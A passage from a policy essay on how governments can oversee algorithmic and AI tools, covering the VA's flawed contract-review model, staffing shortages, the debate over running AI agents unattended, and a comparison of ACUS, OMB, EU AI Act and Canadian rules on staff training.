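Lavingia had also given the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. He said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. ProPublica found that he told the model to spare "direct patient care" without explaining what hospitals need to provide it. The model therefore flagged internet services as several steps removed from patients. It also flagged a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, even though it had failed to extract any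 information about that contract.

More than 500 contracts were on the list because the model had classified the work as something the VA's own staff could easily do. Lavingia acknowledged that some of those jobs might be better left to contractors, and that a hiring freeze prevented the VA from hiring people to do them. Coglianese, who thinks agencies should sometimes prefer a well-tested tool to human judgement, told ProPublica that he doubted an off-the-shelf language model was reliable enough for this.

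The VA's press secretary defended the exercise as a "commonsense precedent" and said that the department cancelled or reduced contracts only after multiple reviews by its employees, including contracting experts and senior staff. The press secretary also said that the VA would not end a contract for services to veterans, or for work it couldn't do itself, without a contingency plan. Lavingia admitted mistakes but said that he had expected others to vet the list and that VA staff later corrected the wrong values.

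ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. The reviewers may have had their own reasons for the cancellations, so this doesn't prove that the tool caused them. But VA employees said the process was so opaque that they couldn't see who had made the final decisions. Outsiders therefore can't verify the department's account of its reviews either. Two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate.

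The case is an imperfect test of whether technical skill is enough, because Lavingia had no formal training in AI and some of the faults were technical, such as cutting off most of each document. A better engineer would have avoided those faults but could still have classified internet access as inessential. VA staff needed no technical skill to catch many of the errors. A nurse would know what a ceiling lift is for, and anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen about 1,100 contracts with the same price, totaling more than $37 billion.

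The faults became public because somebody leaked the list and the code. Lavingia had already published a version of the code, hoping others would improve it. Publishing it was to his credit and let outside experts comment on his exact instructions, but it would have been more useful before the VA started acting on the list.

### Evaluators without data

An agency can hire people to test a tool, but those testers also depend on what the agency gives them. Abigail Haddad, a former engineer in the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps, makes this point about translation software in FedScoop's *How to use machine translation responsibly in government*. The Department of Justice had encouraged agencies to use machine translation for people with limited English. Haddad advises agencies to test several systems on their own documents, have qualified people rate the translations alongside those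 of human translators, and keep testing after launch.

Haddad saw some agencies do this sort of evaluation well, but elsewhere teams couldn't evaluate AI tools properly because the government wouldn't give them post-launch data. This is one person's experience, and Haddad doesn't say how common the problem was. But the need for post-launch data applies to almost any tool, because staff rarely use a tool on exactly the mix of cases in the original test.

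Suppose an evaluator tests a translation tool on routine letters and finds serious errors in 2% of them. After launch, staff also use it for medical records, which make up 30% of the documents, and it makes serious errors in 20% of those. The overall rate is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20%, or 7.4%. Even a highly skilled evaluator will keep reporting 2% if they never see what staff put into the tool.

Agencies sometimes have good reasons to withhold data, such as protecting medical records, but they can let evaluators work on the agency's premises or give them a sample with the names removed. Refusing to test tools can also leave employees using less secure ones. At one agency Haddad worked with, employees were putting somewhat sensitive material into Google Translate. A secure tool with even basic testing would have protected the material and shown which documents still needed a human translator.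 Haddad adds that federal employees remain responsible for choosing the vendor, wording the contract and deciding what the vendor must deliver, even when contractors do the work.

### What an agency needs to question a supplier

An agency without engineers can put hard questions to a supplier if it has the following:

- **Someone who knows the work.** This employee needs time to decide a sample of cases without the tool and compare the results. In Michigan, 20 cases would have been enough.
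- **Cases that the tool ought to catch.** CMS had some known inconsistencies to look for. Without such cases, staff can check what a tool flags but not what it misses.
- **A written account of how the tool treats a case.** For a set of rules like the one in Arkansas, it should be complete enough for a specialist to recalculate a result by hand. For a language model, it should include the instructions, the name and version of the model, and how much of each document the model receives.
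- **Records from actual use.** The agency should have a right to the inputs, outputs and final decisions, and be able to give them to an evaluator.
- **The power to stop.** Somebody at the agency must be able to pause the tool while the supplier investigates.

The agency has to secure most of this in the contract before it pays, because a supplier has little reason to offer it afterwards. It should also ask for evidence instead of assurances. The president of the Arkansas vendor said of the diabetes omission, "As far as we knew, we were doing it the right way." He may well have been sincere, so asking him whether the software was correct would have achieved nothing, but comparing 20 worked cases with InterRAI's design would probably have exposed the problem.

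A written account is less helpful for a model that has learned patterns from data, because even a complete description may not let anyone recalculate a score by hand. The agency then has to rely more on testing. It will also need a statistician, perhaps a borrowed one, to find moderate errors or differences between groups of claimants. The failures described here became famous because they were large. The simple checks that would have caught them could easily miss a fault that gives one group an hour less care a week.

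Staff also need enough time to use what they know. In 2025, before Lavingia arrived, some VA employees were limited to 255 characters when justifying contracts that DOGE wanted to cancel, and one recalled having only a few hours to respond. An employee could explain what a ceiling lift does in 255 characters, but might need more than a few hours to find out which hospital systems depend on a contract for "data services".

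## Whether government can recruit and keep the experts

An agency that wants to question its suppliers needs experts, who are scarce. The US government lost far more technologists in 2025 than it hired, and the British government has trouble filling digital posts at the salaries it offers. If agencies can't hire experts, a rule that requires expertise will either stop them from using algorithmic tools or, more likely, lead them to comply only on paper.

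### Departures from the US government

According to Nextgov's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026), 19,519 technology, data and telecommunications employees left the federal government between 20 January and 31 December 2025. The net loss was 17,228, which implies that agencies hired about 2,300, or one for every eight or nine who left. The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports nearly 378,000 departures from major agencies across all occupations in 2025 and about 127,000 hires, or about one for every three who left. The two counts cover slightly different periods and agencies, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The government seems to have replaced technologists much more slowly than other staff, in a year when its large agencies reported an average of 211 uses of AI each.

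These figures are only a rough guide to AI expertise, because they include telecommunications specialists who may never work with a fraud model and leave out statisticians, who could test one. The effects so far are mixed. *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* reports that the departures stalled the overhaul of a system for tracking diseases such as tuberculosis, but it also quotes the view that there had been no major disruptions "across the board".

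More recent totals are hard to establish. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, publishes monthly workforce data, but its *Workforce Changes* says the September 2026 figures are incomplete for the Defense Department, now called the Department of War. Heckman (2026) reported on 1 December that OPM had disabled public access to two dashboards as a precaution while it reviewed the data behind them (*OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information*).

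The departures are most clearly linked to AI at the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, which lost about 40% of its IT staff in 2025. The agency wants to use more AI, but the Government Accountability Office found gaps in its capacity that could hinder this, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026).

OPM is supposed to help other agencies hire, and it has shrunk too. MeriTalk reports that OPM lost 1,052 employees, or 35% of its staff, between the end of 2024 and March 2026. Of those who left, 57% had at least 11 years of federal service. GAO warns that the cuts could add to OPM's existing skills gaps. OPM has proposed using AI tools in offices with fewer staff. That may be sensible for routine work, but an office that has lost many experienced people has fewer who would notice a bad output.

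### From 18F to the Tech Force

The government also broke up two of the shared teams that agencies could have turned to. The US Digital Service had helped agencies improve their services. In January 2025 President Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service and made it the base for the Department of Government Efficiency, and its job became finding cuts. DOGE quickly put software engineers into agencies. One of them, Sahil Lavingia, worked at the VA, where his contract tool was wrong about what hospitals need. An agency can therefore gain engineers without gaining anyone whose job is to check its tools.

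GSA closed 18F in March 2025. By May, former 18F staff were arguing that GSA was losing money without them, according to a George Mason University news digest. Their claim is plausible because 18F charged agencies for its work, but the people making it had just lost their jobs.

Some shared programmes survived. GSA started a new class of Presidential Innovation Fellows in 2026, and the US Digital Corps, a fellowship for early-career technologists, graduated its largest class yet in July. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told the graduates, "This government has starved for talent" (Robles 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). By then OPM had returned to recruiting methods that the Biden administration had also used, such as job websites for students and postings shared by several agencies (Newhouse 2026, *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar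 recruiting playbook*).

The main new programme is the US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into agencies for two years. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) gives its progress towards a first cohort of 1,000:

| Date in 2026 | Tech Force engineers who had started work |
|---|---|
| May | 10 |
| June | About 60 |
| 17 November | About 500 |

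Kupor said the programme was "going really well", and an OPM spokesperson said it would reach its goal. Hiring has sped up. The programme added about 440 people in the five months after June, and at that rate it would reach 1,000 around May 2027. But 500 engineers equal only about 3% of the net loss in 2025, and 1,000 would equal about 6%. Agencies also hire technologists in other ways, so the government may have made up more of the loss than that.

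The two-year term is a bigger problem for overseeing tools. A programme with 1,000 people on two-year terms must replace 500 of them a year, even if nobody quits early. An engineer who spends six months learning how a benefits office works has only 18 months left to oversee a fraud model that may be in use for much longer.

By May, OPM had hired about 200 people for the programme, but only ten had started. Dawn Zimmer, the chief information officer of the Department of Energy, said in June that getting new recruits into their jobs took a long time. Pete Waterman, who runs the federal programme for approving cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn that veterans' preference, which gives former members of the armed forces an advantage in federal hiring, had made hiring through the Tech Force difficult. He spent time on administrative leave because of the post, which may discourage other officials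 from explaining why hiring is slow.

The Tech Force also has to find agencies that are ready for its candidates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* explains why agencies that recruit from a shared pool often aren't ready. They don't plan for the new staff, and hiring managers may hear about the pool too late to prepare, or not at all. Recruiting for one department at a time might help, because the department would have to decide what it wanted people for. The Tech Force already has a NASA version and a Pentagon one, which Graham (2026) describes in *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports that Kupor plans more.

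### New recruits or experienced staff

In August 2026 OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and set a government-wide goal that at least 33% of external hires be early in their careers (Newhouse 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing*). Younger recruits often cost less to employ and may know the latest models better than their managers do.

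In June, the chief human capital officers, who run personnel for the main federal agencies, instead stressed improving the skills of mid-career staff, according to *Agencies look to AI to improve hiring and build workforce skills* (Newhouse, 2026). They also looked to AI to improve hiring.

Agencies' experience so far strongly supports the officers' emphasis on mid-career staff. The people who spotted bad outputs in Allegheny County and at CMS knew the casework or the regulations, which take years to learn. Teaching an experienced benefits officer to read a test report is probably quicker than teaching a new engineer benefit law. The officer still couldn't design the test, so an agency needs both kinds of staff, but a target for early-career hires doesn't help it keep experienced ones.

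Using AI to hire the experts is less reassuring. A tool that ranks applicants can go wrong like any other risk score, for instance by preferring people who resemble past recruits, and an agency with no experts on staff would have nobody to test it.

### Britain's unfilled posts

Britain has had no cuts on the American scale, but it still can't hire all the technologists it wants. *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the Committee of Public Accounts, the MPs who scrutinise public spending, says that around half of the roles advertised in civil service digital and data campaigns in 2024 went unfilled. That figure covers only advertised roles, not all digital posts. In an earlier National Audit Office survey of 87 government bodies, 70% of respondents said that difficulty recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills was a barrier to adopting AI.

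Pay is an obvious obstacle to recruiting and keeping experts. The committee cites a 35% pay gap, or £30,000 a year, between the public and private sectors for technical architects, who design IT systems. Digital and data staff make up 5.4% of the civil service, against a private-sector benchmark of 8% to 12%. The civil service would need about 50% more of them to reach 8% without growing overall.

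The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told the committee that government relies too much on outsourcing for the more technical roles. That reliance makes the shortage worse than it looks from the vacancy figures, because agencies lack the people who could check their contractors' work.

The government's plans included secondments from companies, "tours of duty", apprenticeships and a digital leader on every public body's executive committee by 2026. The government also promised to assess whether its overall package for digital staff was competitive. The Committee of Public Accounts had raised the skills gap in 2021 and 2023, and remained sceptical that these reforms would work where earlier ones had failed. It asked the departments to explain how the plans would close the gap and by when. Some of the plans may help with only one kind of expertise. For example, a digital leader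 could refuse to buy an untested tool, but would still need somebody to test it.

### Twenty specialists or a team of eight

If experts are scarce and expensive, small agencies have another reason to share them. For example, 20 small agencies could pay for a shared team of eight specialists instead of hiring one each.

The British figures give a rough idea of the cost. If the £30,000 gap is 35% of a technical architect's private-sector salary, that salary is about £85,700 and the civil service salary is about £55,700. Technical architects aren't statisticians, but their salaries are adequate for a comparison.

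| Arrangement | Annual salaries at civil service pay | Annual salaries at private-sector pay |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist in each of 20 agencies | £1.11 million | £1.71 million |
| A shared team of eight | £0.45 million | £0.69 million |

At the same pay, the shared team costs 40% as much because it has 40% as many people. The government could pay the shared team private-sector salaries and still spend about £430,000 a year less than it would on 20 specialists at civil service pay (the top left and bottom right of the table). Paying those salaries might be the easiest way to fill the posts, although other civil servants may resent colleagues who earn 54% more for similar work.

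But eight people may be too few. If each of the 20 agencies has five tools, and each tool takes six weeks of specialist work a year, as guessed earlier, the agencies would need 600 weeks a year. Eight people who each work 46 weeks can supply only 368. The agencies would need about 13 people, which would reduce the saving at civil service pay from 60% to 35%. At private-sector pay, 13 people would cost the same as 20 specialists on civil service salaries. So the case for sharing depends a lot on how much work the tools create.

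The salary figures also leave out pensions, payroll taxes, managers and the cost of recruiting. These mostly rise with the number of staff, so including them would tend to favour the smaller team. But that team would also have to travel and spend time learning the work of 20 agencies. Both arrangements need caseworkers to establish the right answers for test cases, and the table doesn't include their time.

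If agencies filled only half of the posts, ten of the 20 would have no specialist. A half-filled shared team would have four people, who could at least deal with the most dangerous tools first, whichever agency used them. One resignation would reduce a full team's capacity by an eighth, whereas a small agency would lose its only specialist. But the government can close a shared team with a single decision, as it did with 18F.

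### Letting tools run unattended

An agency that can't find enough people may be tempted to run its tools without them. At a conference in Washington in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said that staffing and resource cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop. The department would have to let tools do the work "and then report back to us". Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rojas would let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, run unattended only under certain conditions:

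- The agent has "minimal privileges, minimal role".
- The agency has a very good framework for managing risk and has analysed its networks.
- The agency has a strong "demilitarized zone", a buffer network between its internal systems and the outside world.

He also proposed continuously monitoring the networks and tools under zero-trust principles, under which no user or program gets access just because it is inside the network. He wanted suppliers to improve how they build AI into their products, and the country to agree on some regulation.

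Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view and supported keeping humans in the loop. He said AI was a real threat to security and could make protections once thought extremely secure "meaningless". He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, where "you are still responsible for the consequences".

Both men work for departments among the six with the largest losses of IT staff in 2025, so a shortage of people doesn't by itself settle the question. Rojas is right that an agency can't assign reviewers it doesn't have. The agency is still responsible, as Phogat says and the court held in the NEH case, but Phogat didn't explain where the reviewers would come from.

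Rojas's conditions are mainly about security. They limit what an agent can reach and how much damage an intruder could do through it, but they don't establish whether its outputs are correct. An agent with very few privileges could still mark an eligible farmer's loan application as ineligible. Network monitoring wouldn't detect this, because the network activity would look normal. For tools that affect people's money or rights, his list should at least add a requirement that someone regularly check a sample of decisions.

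That check takes fewer people than reviewing everything. If a tool produced 100,000 outputs a year and an official spent six minutes on each, the reviews would take 10,000 hours, or more than five people working full time. Checking a random sample of 865, as in the earlier calculation, would take one person about half a year. An agency could reasonably rely on a sample when a tool only sorts emails. Sampling is much harder to defend when a tool stops benefits, because it would miss more than 99% of the individual mistakes, and the affected families would go without money.

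Agencies can also reduce the number of tools that need checking. Bill Watkins of the National Nuclear Security Administration told the same conference that his agency limits itself to specific models and monitors them continuously so that staff can trust the outputs. Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress said staff there often propose more AI experiments than her team can support. At the assumed six weeks of specialist time per tool each year, a small agency that cut its tools from five to two would need 12 weeks instead of 30.

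## How guidance should phrase the requirement

Because experts are so scarce, a rule that staff must "understand" an algorithmic tool may be impossible to follow, or so loose that watching a short video satisfies it. A useful rule specifies who needs to know something about the tool, what they need to know, how they show that they know it, and what happens if they don't. Existing rules mostly cover the first two points and leave the others to the agency.

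### Two recommendations and their drafts

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) publishes its drafts, so anyone can see how its wording changed. Its 2023 recommendation covers tools that search old regulations for errors and redundancies. The April draft, *Artificial Intelligence in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (2023), called for training "regulatory decision makers who use algorithmic tools" and for having them "carefully assess the output for further consideration".

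That wording covered only people who both used the software and made the decisions. If an analyst ran the software and passed the results to a director who made the decision, it didn't require either of them to have any training.

In June the organisation's Council proposed replacing "for further consideration" with "before relying on it", as a redline from ACUS (2023) shows. The Council called this a clarification, but it also made the duty stricter by requiring officials to check the output before they rely on it. Under the first wording, an official could skim a list of flagged regulations, decide that it deserved further consideration and never check it properly.

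Between the redline of 9 June and the vote on 15 June, ACUS separated the job of using a tool from the job of assessing its output. The adopted text calls for training the "agency personnel who use algorithmic tools" and has regulatory decision makers assess the output. A director must therefore check the output but, unlike the analyst who runs the tool, has no right to be taught what to look for. This is tolerable for reviewing old regulations, because ACUS limited the recommendation to simple tasks such as finding broken cross-references, which a lawyer can look up. It would be a bad model for fraud flags, because the official who stops a payment might never learn that most flags are wrong.

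In 2024 ACUS addressed tools that help agencies enforce the law, such as those used to choose which companies to inspect. The September draft of its *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) filled the gap by extending training to people who "rely on" a tool's outputs as well as those who use the tool. ACUS changed several words before adopting the recommendation on 12 December.

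| September draft | Adopted text | What the change does |
|---|---|---|
| "any officials" | "any agency personnel" | Clearly includes clerks, analysts and temporary employees |
| "capabilities and risks" | "capabilities, risks, and limits" | Adds what the tool can't do |
| "carefully" assess outputs | "appropriately" assess outputs | Asks for the right check, where the draft asked for effort |
| "explainability" as a factor in assessing risk | Whether decision makers can "understand and explain" an output | Makes the test depend on the people who use the output |

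"Personnel" is the better word because the people who act on outputs often have little formal authority. For example, the HMRC exercise that stopped child benefit payments relied on temporary staff. It is still unclear whether the word covers contractors.

ACUS's 9 December redline shows that "limits" was the last of these changes. A risk is something that may go wrong, while a limit is something the tool could never do. Travel data can't record a family driving home over the Irish border, however well the matching software works. Staff taught only about "risks" might have learned that some matches were wrong, but not which ones.

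Replacing "carefully" with "appropriately" helps because people can carefully do the wrong thing, such as reading a generated summary three times without opening the interview it summarises. It also lets the amount of checking rise with the stakes. The drawback is that nobody can call a check inappropriate until the agency has decided what an appropriate one is, whereas a supervisor can usually tell when somebody has rushed.

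The last change applies the standard to the decision makers who use a tool. A chart of a model's variables might make it explainable to a statistician but mean nothing to an inspector. The adopted wording also covers the output rather than the model, so a detective could meet the standard without knowing how anyone built the face-matching software. It now appears among the things to consider before an agency adopts a tool, when rejecting the tool is still easy. However, agencies need only consider "whether and to what extent" decision makers can understand and explain the output, so an agency could conclude that they can't and buy the tool anyway.

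In 2023, ACUS wanted decision makers to assess the output, but in 2024 it wanted personnel only to "understand how to appropriately assess" it. An official who knows how to check a flag but never does would satisfy the literal wording of the 2024 recommendation. ACUS can't have meant that, but a good rule should require officials both to know how to check the output and to check it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), the study that ACUS commissioned for the project, recommended public consultation, plans for retiring failed tools and central oversight. It did not recommend staff training, so the training requirement does not come from its recommendations. Karanicolas considered a "human in the loop" unsatisfactory because human review isn't always meaningful. He also complained that buzzwords such as "explainable" have no proper operational definition,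 and the same complaint applies to "understand and explain".

### Access to expertise

The Administrative Conference of the United States had taken a different approach in 2020. Statement #20, its general advice on AI, says agencies should "ensure they have access to the technical expertise" to choose, integrate, oversee and update their systems. It suggests that agencies without these skills bring in academics temporarily, hold prize competitions, sign research agreements with universities or consult outside advisers. Under this wording, no individual official needs to understand anything about the tool, as long as the agency can call on someone who does.

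The statement accepts that operators may sometimes miss a system's errors, for example when the system has recently performed much better than the alternatives. But it warns that staff who rely on outputs automatically may hand their discretion to the system's designer. It therefore calls for the officials responsible for a decision to have both the "knowledge and power" to answer for it.

Unfortunately, the training paragraphs of 2023 and 2024 no longer include the word "power". The acting head of the National Endowment for the Humanities recognised bad outputs but couldn't stop the cancellations, so training would have made no difference to him.

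All three ACUS texts are advice that agencies can ignore without breaking any rule, so the wording matters mainly when someone with more authority copies it.

### The White House memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, has that authority over federal agencies. In 2024, under President Biden, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) set minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), which kept a set of minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both documents to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.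 This may be why so much of the content survived the change of president.

M-25-21 requires "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" so that operators can interpret and act on the AI's output and manage the risks. The training should be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it. The 2024 version also told agencies to combat automation bias, which the 2025 version doesn't mention.

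"Interpret and act on" is better than "understand" because it describes work that others can observe an operator doing. The requirement also calls for training on the specific system, so a general AI course won't be enough. M-25-21 separately expects all federal staff to have "foundational knowledge" of using AI responsibly. But OMB doesn't define "operators", so the rule could miss a manager who never uses the software but signs off on the operator's work. ACUS left the same gap in 2023. It is also unclear what "assessment" involves. An agency could give operators a demanding test on real cases or only ask for feedback on the course.

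An agency must safely stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet the minimum practices, which is an unusually strong consequence. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document their compliance, although Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* gives the date as 15 April. OMB still treated M-25-21 as in force in December 2025, when its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies to check free, open-source language models against that memo before use.

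An agency can avoid the rule in several ways:

- It can run a pilot of limited scale and duration, which is exempt.
- Its chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary of it.
- It can argue that the output isn't a "principal basis" for its decisions. OMB presumes that detecting fraud in government services is high-impact when the output is a principal basis for what the agency does, but an agency can try to show in writing that a flag merely prompts a human review.
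- It can use software whose behaviour depends entirely on rules that people wrote, because M-25-21 doesn't count this as AI.

The last exception is the most troubling because the British travel-data match and the Arkansas home care formula were both rules that people wrote, and both caused people to lose money or care they were entitled to. ACUS chose a better definition. Its April 2023 draft defined an algorithmic tool by its "series of rules", and by May the definition covered "rules or inferences drawn from data".

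M-25-21 also creates no rights for the public. A claimant can't sue under it on the grounds that the person who stopped a payment had no training, so enforcement depends on the agency and OMB.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out the requirement in three articles. Article 4 requires organisations that supply or use AI to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. How much they need depends on the staff's experience, the setting and the people affected. This duty has applied since 2 February 2025.

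Articles 14 and 26 cover "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits or to reduce or reclaim them. Article 14 is mainly about design. The supplier must build the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system

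Article 26 then requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The reference to "authority" restores a requirement that ACUS left out after 2020. Dividing the duty between supplier and agency also makes sense, because training cannot help an official whose screen shows an unexplained number.

For some face searches and other remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing and migration, where a false match can lead to detention, if they consider it disproportionate.

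Under the original act, Articles 14 and 26 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as public benefits. It also proposed replacing Article 4's duty on organisations with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. Because the proposal could change both the dates and the duties, an agency needs to work from the current consolidated text.

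The proposed change to Article 4 would matter less for a benefits agency than it seems. "Sufficient" literacy "to their best extent" was already a soft standard, and Article 26 would still require competent people for high-risk systems. Staff who use tools not classed as high-risk, such as an assistant that summarises case notes, would lose most.

### Canada's sliding scale

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in place since 2019, is one of the foreign models that Karanicolas considers useful. A department scores each system on a questionnaire, which puts it at one of four levels according to how serious and how reversible its effects are. The training duties then rise with the level. The original scale was:

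| Impact of the decision | Training duty |
|---|---|
| Level I: little or none, easily reversible | None |
| Level II: moderate, likely to be reversible | Documentation on the system's design and functionality |
| Level III: high, difficult to reverse | The same documentation, and completed training courses |
| Level IV: very high, irreversible | The same documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion |

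Requiring staff to understand a tool in proportion to its impact is sensible when trained people are scarce. A department shouldn't spend a day teaching staff about software that sorts parking permits while nobody has time to study software that refuses visas. But each department scores the impact of its own system, and a low score means less work, so the scale depends on departments scoring honestly.

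The content of the training is less convincing. Under the directive, employees should be able to review, explain and oversee the system, but the documentation covers its design and functionality. An employee could read all of it and still not know how often the system is wrong about the department's own cases. Even at the top level, the department only has to verify that employees completed the course.

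### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Who it is about | What they must have | How they show it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACUS, 2020 | The agency | Access to technical expertise | Not stated | No penalty |
| ACUS, 2023 | Staff who use the tool | Training on capabilities and risks | Not stated | No penalty |
| ACUS, 2024 | Staff who use the tool or rely on it | Training on capabilities, risks and limits, and knowing how to assess outputs | Not stated | No penalty |
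| OMB, 2025 | Operators of high-impact AI | Ability to interpret and act on outputs | An undefined "assessment" | The agency must stop using the tool, unless it has a waiver |
| EU, Article 4 (2024 text) | Staff who use AI | "Sufficient" AI literacy | Not stated | Left to national law |
| EU, Article 26 | People overseeing high-risk AI | Competence, training, authority and support | Not stated | Possible fines, though each country decides whether to fine public bodies |
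| Canada, 2019 | Employees, depending on impact | Documentation and courses | Proof of completion at Level IV | Internal government measures |

The fourth column is almost empty. Governments have spent years refining what staff should know but have put hardly any effort into working out how to check whether they know it.

### Training received

Most of these rules require training because it is easy to order and an inspector can check it quickly by counting certificates. Requiring training also protects junior staff, since an agency can hardly blame them for a tool's mistakes if it never taught them about the tool.

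A training certificate proves only that someone attended. The Pakistani doctors who followed bad advice from ChatGPT had all completed 20 hours of training, and they would have satisfied every training rule in the table. Requiring "adequate" training doesn't help much, because the person who decides whether the course was adequate is usually the person who bought it. A department under pressure will report that 100% of its staff are trained, which may be true even if they can't recognize a tool's bad advice.

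A training requirement is better if it lists the facts the course must cover. "Staff must know how many of every 100 flags proved correct last quarter" is more specific than "staff must receive adequate training on risks", and much harder to satisfy with a generic video.

### Understanding shown

A rule could instead require staff to demonstrate their understanding in a test. This is closer to what the public cares about, and it makes the requirement less vague because the test defines what "understand" means. It also lets experienced officers skip a course they don't need.

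However, the test must score the two kinds of mistake separately, clearing a fraudulent claim and upholding a flag on a legitimate one. Suppose an agency gives officers a random set of flags from the earlier example, in which about 15% of flagged claims were fraudulent, and sets a pass mark of 80%. An officer who clears every claim without opening a file will score about 85% and catch no fraud. If the tool is usually right, an officer who accepts everything will pass just as easily.

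Tests on real cases are also expensive, since investigators must first establish the right answers. Staff may reasonably worry that managers will use the results to get rid of people. If the test cases stay the same, they will leak, and after a year or two officers will recognize them and know the answers.

### An expert to call

Statement #20 has the most realistic wording on staffing. It doesn't require caseworkers to develop a statistician's expertise, and a small agency could comply by joining a shared team. It is probably the right rule for decisions about buying and testing tools.

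A clause that only requires "access" to an expert is weak because "access" can mean almost anything. A supplier's helpline would count, although the supplier has an interest in reporting that the tool is fine. A central team with a four-month waiting list would also count. Caseworkers also have to suspect a problem before they ask anyone about it. A better clause would name the expert, require independence from the supplier, set a deadline for answering and give somebody the power to pause the tool while staff wait.

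### Warnings attached to the output

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the challenge to COMPAS mentioned earlier, the Wisconsin Supreme Court tried another approach. It let judges go on considering the tool's scores for the risk of reoffending but required written warnings in the reports that contain them:

- The supplier treats its method as a trade secret, so the court can't see how the tool weighs each factor.
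- The scores come from data on groups and can't identify a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its developers didn't design it for sentencing.

A warning costs almost nothing, and decision makers see it as they decide, when they may have forgotten a course they took months earlier. It also reaches people who missed the course.

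But it is hard to see how a judge could act on these warnings, since none of them contained an error rate. A judge who read that studies had "raised questions" about race couldn't tell whether to lower a Black defendant's score slightly, ignore it or carry on as before. The judges who wrote the warnings weren't much better informed. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem and recalled that the judges got few answers when they asked the lawyers how it worked.

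A busy judge will also soon stop reading the warnings if every report carries the same five sentences. In the trial that put a traffic light on each of ChatGPT's recommendations, the doctors at least had a warning that varied from case to case.

The *Loomis* court also barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. This condition deserves more attention than the warnings because it requires the judge to have a reason that doesn't depend on the tool. Judges can treat it as a formality too, by adding a standard paragraph about "other factors", but a defendant can at least challenge those factors on appeal.

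A *Loomis*-style warning on a fraud flag might read, "This flag is based on group data and may not be accurate for an individual." A more useful warning would read, "About 15 in 100 claims with this flag are fraudulent. Check the payroll record before you write to the claimant."

### A clause for a benefits agency

None of the four approaches is good enough alone, but they can cover for one another. A benefits agency could adopt something like this:

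1. This clause covers any software that scores, flags, matches or summarises claims, whether people wrote its rules or it learned them from data. It applies to everyone who handles or decides those claims, including temporary staff and contractors.
2. The agency must give these people a notice of no more than one page. It must state what an output means, how many in 100 outputs proved right at the last check, which kinds of case the tool often gets wrong, what evidence could confirm or refute an output, and whom to contact about a problem. If the agency doesn't know one of these things, it must admit this in the notice.
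3. Before acting on outputs, each official must judge 20 past outputs, ten right and ten wrong, without knowing the split. The official must judge at least seven of each ten correctly, may retake the test once with new cases, and must pass again every year and after any significant change to the tool.
4. No official may stop, reduce or refuse a payment because of an output alone. The official must record the other evidence, and must have the time and authority to reject the output.
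5. Before a payment stops, the agency must send the claimant the evidence, disclose that it used a tool, and allow two weeks for a reply.
6. A named manager must have access to a specialist who is independent of the supplier. Every three months, and whenever the tool, the data or the procedure changes, the specialist must check a random sample of 100 outputs and update the notice.
7. An official who hasn't passed the test may not act on outputs. If the notice is out of date, nobody may. If a check produces a much worse result than the notice gives, the manager must pause the tool until the specialist has found the reason.

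### Testing the clause on the fraud flag

In the earlier example, the tool screened 100,000 claims, 1% of them fraudulent, and flagged 900 frauds and 4,950 honest claims.

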